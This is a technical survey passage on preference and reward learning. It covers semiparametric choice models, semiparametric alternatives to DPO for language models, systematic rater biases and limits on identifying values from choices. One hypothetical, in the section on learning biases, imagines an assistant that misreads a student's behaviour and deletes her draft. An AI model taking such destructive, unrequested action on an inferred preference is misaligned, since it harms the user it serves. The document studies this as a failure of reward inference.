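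In Klein and Spady's simulations, leaving the error distribution unspecified reduced precision only modestly. But Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025), in *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, report that researchers have since found that the estimator is very difficult to implement and performs poorly in small samples. They propose a more stable version.

The choice of link can matter in real data. Horowitz, in *Semiparametric Single-Index Models*, describes a study that fitted a probit model and a semiparametric model to data on whether 1,100 German manufacturers had introduced an innovation in a product category. Both models expressed each coefficient relative to the one on the number of employees in that category. The probit model gave the firm's total number of employees a relative weight of 0.52 (standard error 0.24), while the semiparametric model gave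 it 0.03 (standard error 0.03). The true weight is unknown, but the two models would lead to different conclusions about whether firm size matters.

Horowitz also shows that when the link is unknown, the weights can be identified only if at least one feature is continuous. Suppose two answers can differ only in whether the first is more accurate and whether it is better written, and that the first answer's chance of winning rises in this order: neither advantage, accuracy alone, writing alone, both. If accuracy has a weight of 1, any weight above 1 on writing fits perfectly, because the analyst can choose an increasing link that passes through all four probabilities. A logit model would give a single weight on writing, but only because it assumes the link's shape.

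### Language models as single-index models

Kallus applies these ideas to language models under the name semiparametric preference optimization (SPO). The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those that stay within a fixed divergence from the original model. When the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance, the best policy π* satisfies the same equation as in DPO, with π₀ the original model and λ set so that the policy just meets the limit:

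r(y) = λh(y) + a constant for the prompt, where h(y) = log(π*(y)/π₀(y))

Suppose raters choose y₁ over y₂ with probability G(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where G is unknown. The constant cancels, which leaves G(λ(h(y₁) − h(y₂))). Since G can have any shape, it can absorb λ as well:

P(y₁ over y₂) = Ψ(h(y₁) − h(y₂))

This is a single-index model with an unknown link Ψ. DPO is the special case in which Ψ is logistic. In the older economic models, the index was a weighted sum of a few features, but here it comes from the language model and can be as complicated as that model allows.

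To find the best policy, a developer needs to know h only up to a single positive scale and a shift for each prompt. Adding 5 to h for every response to a prompt does not change the policy, because the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. If h is twice as large as it should be for every prompt and response, the developer can divide it by a larger number until the policy meets the divergence limit, which requires a set of prompts but no more preference labels. Three responses with h of 2, 1 and 0 therefore lead to the same policy as responses with 4, 2 and 0. Knowing the order of the responses is not enough, because values of 2, 1.9 and 0 lead to a different policy.

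An unknown link might seem to make these relative gaps impossible to learn, since the curve could stretch or squeeze them. A third possible response solves the problem because gaps add up. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. With one increasing link, these gaps must be equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. If raters choose A over C 80% of the time, the link must rise from 70% to 80% when the gap doubles. (A logit model would predict 84%.)

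More generally, suppose a distorted index m(t) fits the choices as well as the true index t. The distorted gaps must also add up, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. Kallus's proof requires the possible comparisons to cover a rich range of gaps, but it doesn't require raters to judge all three pairs for the same prompt, because the model links the comparisons through h.

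Kallus adapts three econometric methods to train the policy:

- Profiled SPO follows Cosslett. It alternates between fitting the best never-decreasing link for the current policy and adjusting the policy with that link held fixed. Kallus proves that it finds the best policy with unlimited data, but not how fast.
- Orthogonalized SPO follows Klein and Spady, and estimates the link by local averaging. Small errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect on the policy. The method can't tell an index from its mirror image, so the developer has to check afterwards that a higher index goes with winning.
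- Ranking SPO builds on a method that Aaron Han published in 1987. Across two comparisons, the index should usually be higher where the rater chose the first response than where the rater chose the second. The method picks the policy for which this is true most often.

Ranking SPO compares each index with many others, while maximum score compares it only with zero. The ranking approach can therefore learn the sizes of gaps and, for linear indices, converge at the n^(−1/2) rate. But counting correct rankings does not work with gradient-based training, so Kallus uses a smooth substitute in the experiments. DPO minimises −log F(s) for each comparison, where s is the gap in implicit reward, and the substitute minimises −log F(sᵢ + sⱼ) over pairs of comparisons i and j. This reintroduces the logistic curve, and the convergence guarantee for exact ranking does not cover the substitute.

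### Experiments with a wrong link

Kallus first tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, whose rewards depended on 20 normally distributed features of the situation. Each of 1,000 runs trained a small neural network on 1,000 comparisons. The link was

½F(4(u − s)) + ½F(4(u + s))

where u is the gap in reward and s is a shift between 0 and 1.5. With no shift, the link is logistic, and the better action wins 98% of the time at a gap of 1. With a shift of 1.5, it wins 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. This is how raters would behave if half of them favoured the action listed first by 1.5 units and the other half favoured the one listed second.

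Kallus compared the policies' average rewards at a KL divergence of 0.2 from the starting policy. With a logistic link, all the methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO got steadily worse. The ranking method did too, although it withstood small shifts better than DPO. The profiled method did less well overall but was hardly affected by the shift. The orthogonalized method did best at every shift.

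In the second experiment, a small, lightly fine-tuned language model, Qwen3-0.6B, generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Kallus treated a separate reward model's scores for these responses as the true rewards. He then rescaled the reward gaps to a standard deviation of 1 and simulated raters' choices using a gentler version of the same link, without the factor of 4. The methods again gave similar results with a logistic link, and DPO again fell behind as the shift grew. This time the ranking method was the most stable, while the profiled and orthogonalized methods gave noisy results.

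The language model experiment was very small, with four runs for each setting and 25 updates per run from 100 batches of four comparisons. Kallus tested the policies on 64 of the prompts used for training, and advises reading the results qualitatively. The results suggest the method that worked best in theory and in the simulation may be harder to train in a real language model than a simple change to the DPO loss.

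### What a free link leaves fixed

In both experiments, the simulated raters shared one reward function, and their errors did not depend on the prompt or the responses. Kallus's model requires both conditions. If the scale of raters' errors is twice as large for poems as for code, no single link can fit both domains with the correct reward gaps. The method will tend to underestimate the gaps between poems. Because the divergence limit applies to the average over all prompts, the trained policy will then change too little on poems and too much on code. A free link also can't separate stable disagreement between raters from error.

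Maximum score can handle the difference between poems and code, but it treats an option that wins 51% of the time the same as one that wins 99% of the time. A railway company could use it to estimate the journey length at which most people switch to the train, but not how many passengers a new line would attract. With a linear formula for value, the points where options tie still determine the ratios between coefficients. Kallus points out that this fails for flexible reward models, because many reward functions rank every pair of responses the same way but differ in the size of the gaps. Training a language model by maximum score would align it with some reward that ranks responses correctly, but perhaps not with the one that gives the best policy. The sign estimator, which uses the same criterion for a population of raters, has the same limitation.

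Even a single-index model cannot recover the sizes of gaps if those sizes don't affect choices. The careless chooser named the better of any two holidays 90% of the time, whether the gap was 1 or 9. A free link would fit her choices perfectly by staying flat at 90% for all positive gaps, but then any values in the right order would fit equally well. The analyst would not wrongly conclude that the two gaps are equal, but would learn nothing about their sizes. Kallus's convergence guarantees for the orthogonalized and ranking methods exclude such cases by assuming that the link always slopes upwards.

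The amount of data needed also depends on how flexible the policy is. For simple policy classes, Kallus's error bounds for the orthogonalized and ranking methods shrink at nearly the usual n^(−1/2) rate. For one richer class, the bound shrinks at about n^(−1/4) for the orthogonalized method and n^(−1/12) for the ranking method. Halving the bound would then take about 16 times as much data for the orthogonalized method and about 4,000 times as much for the ranking method. These are worst-case guarantees, and the ranking method's strong performance with Qwen3 suggests they may be too pessimistic.

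All three guarantees also assume that the language model can represent the best policy exactly. If it can't, each method has its own best approximation, and these approximations can differ. A developer who no longer assumes a logistic link could therefore still get a different policy depending on which method she uses, however much data she collects.

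## The view that mistakes are systematic and should be modelled as such

The views described so far mostly treat mistakes as random. Even maximum score, which assumes very little about errors, requires that people choose the better of two options more than half the time. Psychologists and behavioural economists have documented many mistakes that violate this assumption because they push most people in the same direction. If such mistakes are common, changing the error distribution won't help, and the model has to describe how people make mistakes.

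### Options that people never noticed

Suppose the cheaper of two phone contracts is worth 2 units more than the other to every customer, but only 40% of customers notice it. Those who notice it choose according to a logit model with a scale of one, so 88% of them pick it. The other 60% take the more expensive contract. The cheaper contract ends up with 35% of sales, and a logit model fitted to all the sales estimates that it is worth 0.61 units less than the other. Maximum score also ranks the more expensive contract higher, because the data don't distinguish customers who never noticed an option from customers who disliked it.

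Economists use the term limited consideration when people choose from only some of the available options. It matters in insurance because economists often estimate risk aversion from the deductibles households choose (the deductible is the part of a claim that the household pays itself). Suppose a household with a 5% chance of making a claim each year pays an extra $60 a year to lower its deductible from $500 to $250. The lower deductible saves it an average of $12.50 a year on claims, so the household looks extremely cautious. But if it never considered the $500 deductible, we can't tell from its choice whether it would have paid the extra $60 to avoid that deductible.

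In 2021 the economists Levon Barseghyan, Maura Coughlin, Francesca Molinari and Joshua Teitelbaum applied this idea to car insurance data. They assumed only that each household considered some minimum number of the available deductibles, and let the options it considered depend on its preferences in any way. Low levels of risk aversion could then explain the data, but only if more than three in four households had overlooked some of the options. Because the assumptions are weak, the method gives a range of possible risk preferences instead of a single estimate.

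### When a learner assumes the wrong options

The same problem arises when a machine infers rewards from behaviour. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and who never saw the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

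In the worst case, the learner concludes the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman who dislikes lava knows of two routes, which cross 10 and 9 squares of lava, and takes the second. A robot wrongly assumes that she chose among routes with 9, 5 and 2 squares. It uses the logit model with a scale of one and considers two hypotheses, that each square is worth −1 to her or that it is worth +1. If the robot used her real options, her choice would favour the first hypothesis by 2.7 to 1. Given the options it assumes, she seems to have picked the route with the most lava, and her choice favours the second hypothesis by more than 1,000 to 1.

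Freedman and colleagues simulated mismatches of this kind on small grids, with 24 randomly generated cases for each type. Most mismatches lost no reward compared with a robot given the person's actual options, and the median loss was zero for every type. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one she had missed, the mean loss was 0.23. When each set contained options the other lacked and the best option was only in the robot's set, the mean loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. This last type is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set.

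They suggest that designers who are unsure should assume a larger set of options, which makes the worst type less likely. But this has limits. Even if the robot in the lava example also knew about the route with 10 squares, the evidence would still favour the wrong hypothesis by about 300 to 1. And the robot in the supermarket went wrong because it assumed too many options.

This problem affects reward models for chatbots less, because the developer knows that raters saw both responses. It is more serious when a system learns by watching people shop, drive or work.

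### Options that change the appeal of other options

People can also make systematic mistakes when they see every option. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. In the example, 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. When a travel agent adds a second London trip, identical except that it has no free coffee, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. Experiments have found such context effects in groups and within individuals.

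No random utility model can produce this pattern, whatever the distribution of its errors or tastes. Anyone who picks London with coffee from the three trips must value it above Paris at that moment, and so would have picked it from the original two. Its share therefore can't rise above 30%. Mixed logit solves the red bus/blue bus problem but can't reproduce this effect.

De Peuter and colleagues build on a psychological model by Andrew Howes and others in which people have stable preferences but perceive their options imperfectly. The chooser roughly estimates each option's value and compares the options one attribute at a time, occasionally getting a comparison wrong. She then picks the option with the highest expected value given what she has perceived. London with coffee clearly beats the extra trip, which is some evidence that London with coffee is good, while Paris has no such easy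 comparison in its favour. Adding the extra trip therefore makes her more confident about London with coffee, although her preferences haven't changed.

Calculating the model's choice probabilities exactly requires averaging over everything the chooser might have perceived, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They tested the model on four datasets of human choices, between hotels, rental properties, electoral districts and cars. They also tested an older model, the linear context logit, in which the weight on each feature depends on the average features of the available options. Finally, they tested a combination of the two models.

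Compared with Bradley–Terry, the combined model reduced the prediction loss on new choices by 6.5% for hotels and by 4–5% for properties and districts. For cars, the older model did best, reducing the loss by 1.7%, compared with 0.9% for the combined model. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few sets of cars to train their networks properly. The hotel and property studies were favourable tests because their designers chose the options to bring out context effects.

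The district data suggest that a small improvement in prediction can come with a large improvement in the estimated values. Participants said which of two electoral districts looked more compact, and separate groups ranked six larger sets of districts. The new model on its own predicted the pairwise choices only 1.8% better than Bradley–Terry, but the values it inferred agreed much better with the separate rankings (a rank correlation of 0.62 against 0.16). The combined model predicted choices better still, but its correlation was lower, at 0.53. These correlations are imprecise because there were only six rankings, and the new model's result depended on prior assumptions about how people perceive options.

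### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Developers who train robots and game-playing agents often ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour. Most assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during the clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the two sums, the usual model is

P(1 over 2) = F(R₁ − R₂)

where F is the logistic curve. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how well the agent acted instead. Let V be the total reward an agent could still collect from a given position if it acted perfectly. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

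D = V(start) − (R + V(end))

which is the reward the agent has thrown away by acting imperfectly. Their model is

P(1 over 2) = F(D₂ − D₁)

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and every step has a reward of −1, so V is −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The first clip ends where V is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends where V is −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

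If annotators judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return, the error is in the developer's interpretation of their answers, because they are answering a different question from the one the developer has in mind.

The models also differ on gambles. Under the partial return model, people prefer a clip in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket to one in which they don't buy a ticket. Knox and colleagues define regret by the expected value of each action, so buying the ticket counts as a mistake even if it wins. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that yields 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who always prefers the better outcome will rank winning first, safety second and losing third, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't learn from her answers whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges decisions by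 their expected value will prefer the safe action when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11.

The partial return model has another weakness when tasks can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in return between two clips of equal length. People's answers therefore can't distinguish the new reward from the original, because choices never fix the zero point of value. But under the new reward the van earns 1 for each step instead of losing 1, so its best plan is never to arrive. The regret model avoids this problem because adding 2 to every step's reward also changes V.

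To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing at random. These losses mean that the typical probability each model gave to a participant's actual answer was 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model was better, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

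Knox and colleagues then used both models to learn rewards from the same answers. Both led to near-optimal driving with large training sets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial return model. Without those comparisons, that model did worse than driving at random.

The difference matters less for ordinary chatbots. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the two models coincide when both clips start from the same position, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions. The models can still differ when people compare unfinished work, such as the first hour of a long programming task.

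### What annotators expect the agent to do

The regret model assumes that annotators judge each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace perfect behaviour with whatever the annotator expects from the agent. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the position it starts from:

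A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the new model, Q and V depend on the annotator's beliefs about the agent. The probability that she prefers one clip is the logistic function of the difference between the two clips' total advantages, with later steps discounted.

Suppose a safe action leads to a reward of 0, and a risky one leads to a position where the agent can win 10 or lose 10, depending on its next move. An annotator who expects perfect play values the risky action at 10 and prefers it. If the trained agent will make the losing move 60% of the time, the risky action is worth −2, and training on her answer teaches the agent to choose the worse action.

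In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the annotator expected it to. Accurate expectations improved the agent's average return in most cases but not all. When the agent never acted at random, its average return was 7.9 if the annotator expected this and 3.5 if the annotator expected random actions half the time. When the agent acted at random half the time, its return was −7.4 if the annotator expected this and −8.5 if the annotator expected no random actions. But when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, its return was higher with an annotator who expected no random actions (3.1) than with one who expected the correct rate (1.5).

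They also tested whether beliefs affect real people's answers. Before comparing clips of a self-driving car, one group watched a video of the car driving safely, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both within the law. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis included only answers participants gave with the highest confidence.

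### Changing the people to fit the model

If a video can change how people answer, a developer could use this effect deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) choose a preference model first and then try to get people to answer as it assumes. They try to change how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves.

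They used a delivery game like the one in the earlier study and tried three methods. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, with 39 to 43 people in each group. This method requires knowing the true rewards, so it only shows what is possible. The second taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice, with 10 people in each group. The third changed only the question, with 9 or 10 people in each group. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

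They repeated the training experiment using a different game for the comparisons and the question experiment using a version of the game with random outcomes. In that version they also targeted the change in expected return, which counts the rewards in a clip and the improvement in the agent's position, including luck. The table shows whether each method moved answers towards the intended model and whether rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from a control group's answers.

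| Method | Intended model | Answers moved towards it? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity shown on screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Regret | No | Yes |
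| New question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random outcomes | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

Training people to follow the partial return model made their answers fit it better but made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identification problems. Training people to follow a model is of little use if even answers that fit it perfectly would leave the rewards undetermined.

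In the different game, the control group already followed the regret model more closely than the group trained in partial return followed the partial return model, and training in regret made no further difference. Participants found it hard to focus after learning a demanding calculation and then a new game.

Most of these groups were very small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, which are not independent when they come from the same person. The participants had also learned the correct rewards before they answered, so the studies can't show whether the same training would distort people's reports of their own values.

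### Why a known bias can help

Modelling a bias can do more than limit the damage it does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased behaviour can reveal more about what people want than perfect behaviour does, provided the learner knows the bias. This is because a biased planner's actions may vary with her values in situations where a perfect planner would act the same way whatever she valued.

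In one simulation, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences had to merge into traffic. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whichever set she had, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about her preferences. When she planned only three steps ahead, she merged under some sets but left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her then removed about half of the learner's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy.

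Chan and colleagues also tested eight departures from perfect planning in small, randomly generated decision problems. These included optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Every departure except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than a perfect planner's at one or more levels. Logit noise was one of those that did, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much worse it is than the best choice.

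The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the learner could end up with worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. A Boltzmann learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her. Chan and colleagues found that the harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between correctly modelled biases.

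In simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even a learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better. But each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have several at once, some of which nobody has described yet.

### Learning the bias from data

Critics object that a richer model can be wrong in more ways. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She may have wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. But an assistant that explains her behaviour by a preference for immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and could delete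 her draft so that she can write it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network to predict a person's actions from a map and her rewards, then searched for the rewards that best explained her actions on other maps. Behaviour alone can't separate biases from values, so they assumed that people plan the same way on similar maps. They also needed a second assumption, and tried two versions. In one, the learner knew the person's rewards on some maps. In the other, it started from a model of perfect planning and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

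They tested both versions on 12 simulated people: a perfect planner, five planners with different biases, and a noisy version of each. They scored each version by the share of the maximum reward that an agent could obtain by acting on the inferred rewards. The version with some rewards known averaged 90%, and the version that started from perfect planning averaged 85% or 86%, depending on the training method. The same kind of network scored 80% if it assumed Boltzmann rationality, 67% if it assumed perfect planning, and below 3% if it started from neither known rewards nor a model of perfect planning.

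Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the drawbacks of using a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For a perfect planner, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, while the network, given some known rewards, scored 87%. Their full results are more favourable to learning. For the six people without noise, the exact algorithm averaged 96% and the network 87%, but for the six with noise, the exact algorithm averaged only 48% and the network 92%.

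These results also count against the view that systematic mistakes matter most. The exact algorithm ignored biases, yet it scored between 88% and 99% for the five biased planners without noise. When noise was added to the perfect planner, the algorithm's score fell from 98% to 9%. On these maps, a wrong assumption about random error lowered the score far more than ignoring a bias did. Bias may have mattered unusually little here, because an agent could score well just by finding the best location, and most of the biased planners still went there.

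## The view that choices alone cannot separate error from preference

Shah and colleagues could learn people's biases only by making a further assumption, either about people's rewards or about how they plan. Sceptics regard this as a general problem. A person's choices depend on both what she values and how she gets from values to choices, and we can't infer either from her choices without assuming something about the other.

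### Opposite values, identical choices

A diner orders soup instead of salad 73% of the time. In the logit model, the probability is F(βd), where F is the logistic function, d is how much more she values soup, and β is the rationality parameter. The usual explanation is that β and d are both 1. The probability is also 73% if both are −1, which would mean that she prefers salad but tends to order whatever she likes less. Analysts exclude this second explanation by requiring β to be positive, but they cannot test that requirement using her orders alone.

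*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example in which opposite preferences, combined with opposite beliefs, lead to the same choice. Alice has a strong poker hand and must call or fold against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money, and judge from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help tell these apart, but only if we assume that she then does what gets her what she wants.

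### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a person's values into behaviour a "planner". A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They assume the learner knows the person's actual policy π exactly, so more observations can't help. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores R and always returns π meets the condition. Someone with this planner would act the same way whatever she valued, so her behaviour is no evidence of her values.

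This planner is obviously contrived, and a learner might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They argue as follows:

1. Any pair that explains the behaviour also generates it, because one only has to apply p to R. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
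2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a useless explanation. One such explanation combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These useless explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

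An assistant that accepted the zero reward would have no reason to choose one action over another. If it instead accepted a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, it would copy her, including her mistakes.

Favouring simple explanations also can't separate the right explanation from one in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again. The reversal adds very little to the program, so "she wants this and pursues it" is about as simple as "she wants the opposite and pursues it backwards". Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that penalising slow programs as well as long ones would not solve the problem.

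### What the theorem does not show

Parts of this argument are less secure than the one-line proof. A program's length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently strange language the right explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that any explanation people would accept is more complex than the useless ones. Such an explanation would need many details about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than it does for wine. The conjecture is plausible, and the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on it.

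The theorem also assumes nothing about people except that simpler explanations of their behavior are more likely. Most of us would accept a further short assumption, "People are more likely to do what gets them what they want", which excludes the mirror-image explanation that people reliably choose what they least want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and stress that observation alone cannot establish them. They still think it may be possible to learn preferences. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some normative assumptions, and a few weak ones might be enough when combined with plenty of data.

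Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a proof that, whatever an agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. This result describes the worst case over all reward functions, including those of people who want to be harmed, so it doesn't predict how badly a learner would do with real people.

### Rankings that no choice contradicts

Some economists accept that choices can't reveal the values behind them and try to do without those values. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare directly in terms of choice. Option A is unambiguously better than option B if the person never chooses B in any relevant situation where both are available, whatever the default, the order of the options or the time of the decision.

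Suppose an experimenter shows someone an arbitrary number and then offers her either a mug or a sum of money. After seeing a low number, she takes the mug if the sum is below £8. After seeing a high number, she takes it if the sum is below £14. The mug is then unambiguously better than any sum below £8 and unambiguously worse than any sum above £14. The criterion doesn't rank the mug against sums between £8 and £14, so if she loses the mug, we can say only that fair compensation lies somewhere in that range.

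The rankings can't form a circle, assuming that the analyst knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options and that the person always chooses something. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the person couldn't choose any of the three, because each would be ruled out by another. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a relevant choice.

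The analyst still has to decide which choices are relevant. If someone plans to save but spends the money when the time comes, one analyst might trust the plan and another the later choice. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." They prefer to count both choices and accept that the criterion will not rank the two options.

Random error is a bigger problem. The careless chooser named the better of any two holidays 90% of the time, so she sometimes chose each holiday over each of the others. Applied literally, the criterion would rank none of them. The same would eventually happen with anyone who follows a logit model, because the model gives every option some chance of being chosen. The criterion is better suited to choices that vary with identifiable circumstances. It also can't detect a mistake that people make in all circumstances, as when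 a household always overlooks a cheaper insurance deductible.

### Bounds when the default matters

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, accept stronger assumptions in order to learn more. In their example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When they have to opt out, 65% do. The method makes four assumptions:

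- The default does not affect what customers want.
- Which default a customer faces is unrelated to how she would choose.
- A customer who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- Nobody does the opposite of the default, giving permission only when refusal is the default.

The 40% who opt in would then give permission under either default, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either. The remaining 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% want to share their data. The choices don't show what the other 25% want, so the proportion of all customers who want to share their data lies between 40% and 65%.

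The bounds depend heavily on the last assumption. The data would look the same if 5% of customers always gave permission, 60% followed the default and 35% did the opposite of the default. We would then know the wishes of only 5% of customers, and the bounds would widen to 5% and 100%.

Goldin and Reck also applied the method to an American firm that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in 1998. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The table shows what these figures imply for the whole workforce. Each of the last three rows adds its own assumption to the four above.

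| Assumptions | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Consistent employees are at least as likely as others to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Among employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, consistency is unrelated to preference | 75.0% |
| Employees make an active choice only when enough is at stake for them | 69.2% |

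The data partly support the third row's assumption, since groups with more consistent employees also contained more who preferred to enrol. The assumptions in the last two rows each produce a single figure, but choosing between them requires a view about why people stick with defaults.

All these figures could be wrong if a bias affects people under both defaults. For example, an employee might refuse to enrol under either default because she gives too little weight to the future. Goldin and Reck found some evidence against this. Employees had to stay for two years to keep the employer's contributions, and the groups that most often preferred to enrol were also the most likely to stay that long.

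### When response times reveal a preference

Another response is to record how long people take to choose. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so decision times may help to separate preference from error. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) worked out the conditions under which they do in *Time Will Tell*.

In their model, the train's utility to a traveller minus the car's is a gap that fluctuates. She takes the train when the gap is positive, and she prefers the train if the average gap is positive. Choice frequencies show only how often the gap is positive. If she takes the train 60% of the time, the gap might be 1 on those trips and −3 on the others. The average would then be −0.6, so she would prefer the car. Without an assumption about the gap's distribution, her choices don't reveal which she prefers.

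Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add the assumption that a larger gap in either direction leads to a faster decision. Let p be the share of decisions in which she takes the train, and let H₁(t) and H₂(t) be the shares of train and car decisions that she makes within time t. Her choices reveal a preference for the train if

p · H₁(t) ≥ (1 − p) · H₂(t) for every t

In other words, whatever time limit we set, she has chosen the train within it at least as often as the car. Decisions within a given time are those with a gap above a certain size. The condition therefore means that, for every size g, gaps larger than g favour the train at least as often as the car. The average gap equals

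∫ [P(gap > g) − P(gap < −g)] dg

over all positive g, so it can't be negative. The argument works for any error distribution, and the analyst doesn't need to know how quickly decision time falls as the gap grows.

If she chose the train 60 times and the car 40 times, and the car decisions were generally slower, the condition would hold. If she made 30 car decisions but only 15 train decisions within two seconds, it would fail and the analyst would draw no conclusion, because those quick car decisions might reflect very large gaps. If a logit or probit model is correct, the analyst loses no valid conclusions by requiring the condition, because any model with symmetric errors satisfies it in favour of the better option.

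Response times can also rank options that people never compared. If someone chooses tea over coffee slowly and tea over milk quickly, she probably prefers coffee to milk. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, if errors are symmetric, the analyst should compare response times at percentiles set by how often she chooses tea, rather than average or median times. If she chooses tea over coffee 60% of the time, the analyst should find the time within which she makes two-thirds of those tea choices, because 40/60 is two-thirds. If she chooses tea over milk 80% of the time, the share is 20/80, or a quarter. The longer of the two times indicates the smaller difference in how much she values the drinks.

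### What the theorem on response times assumes

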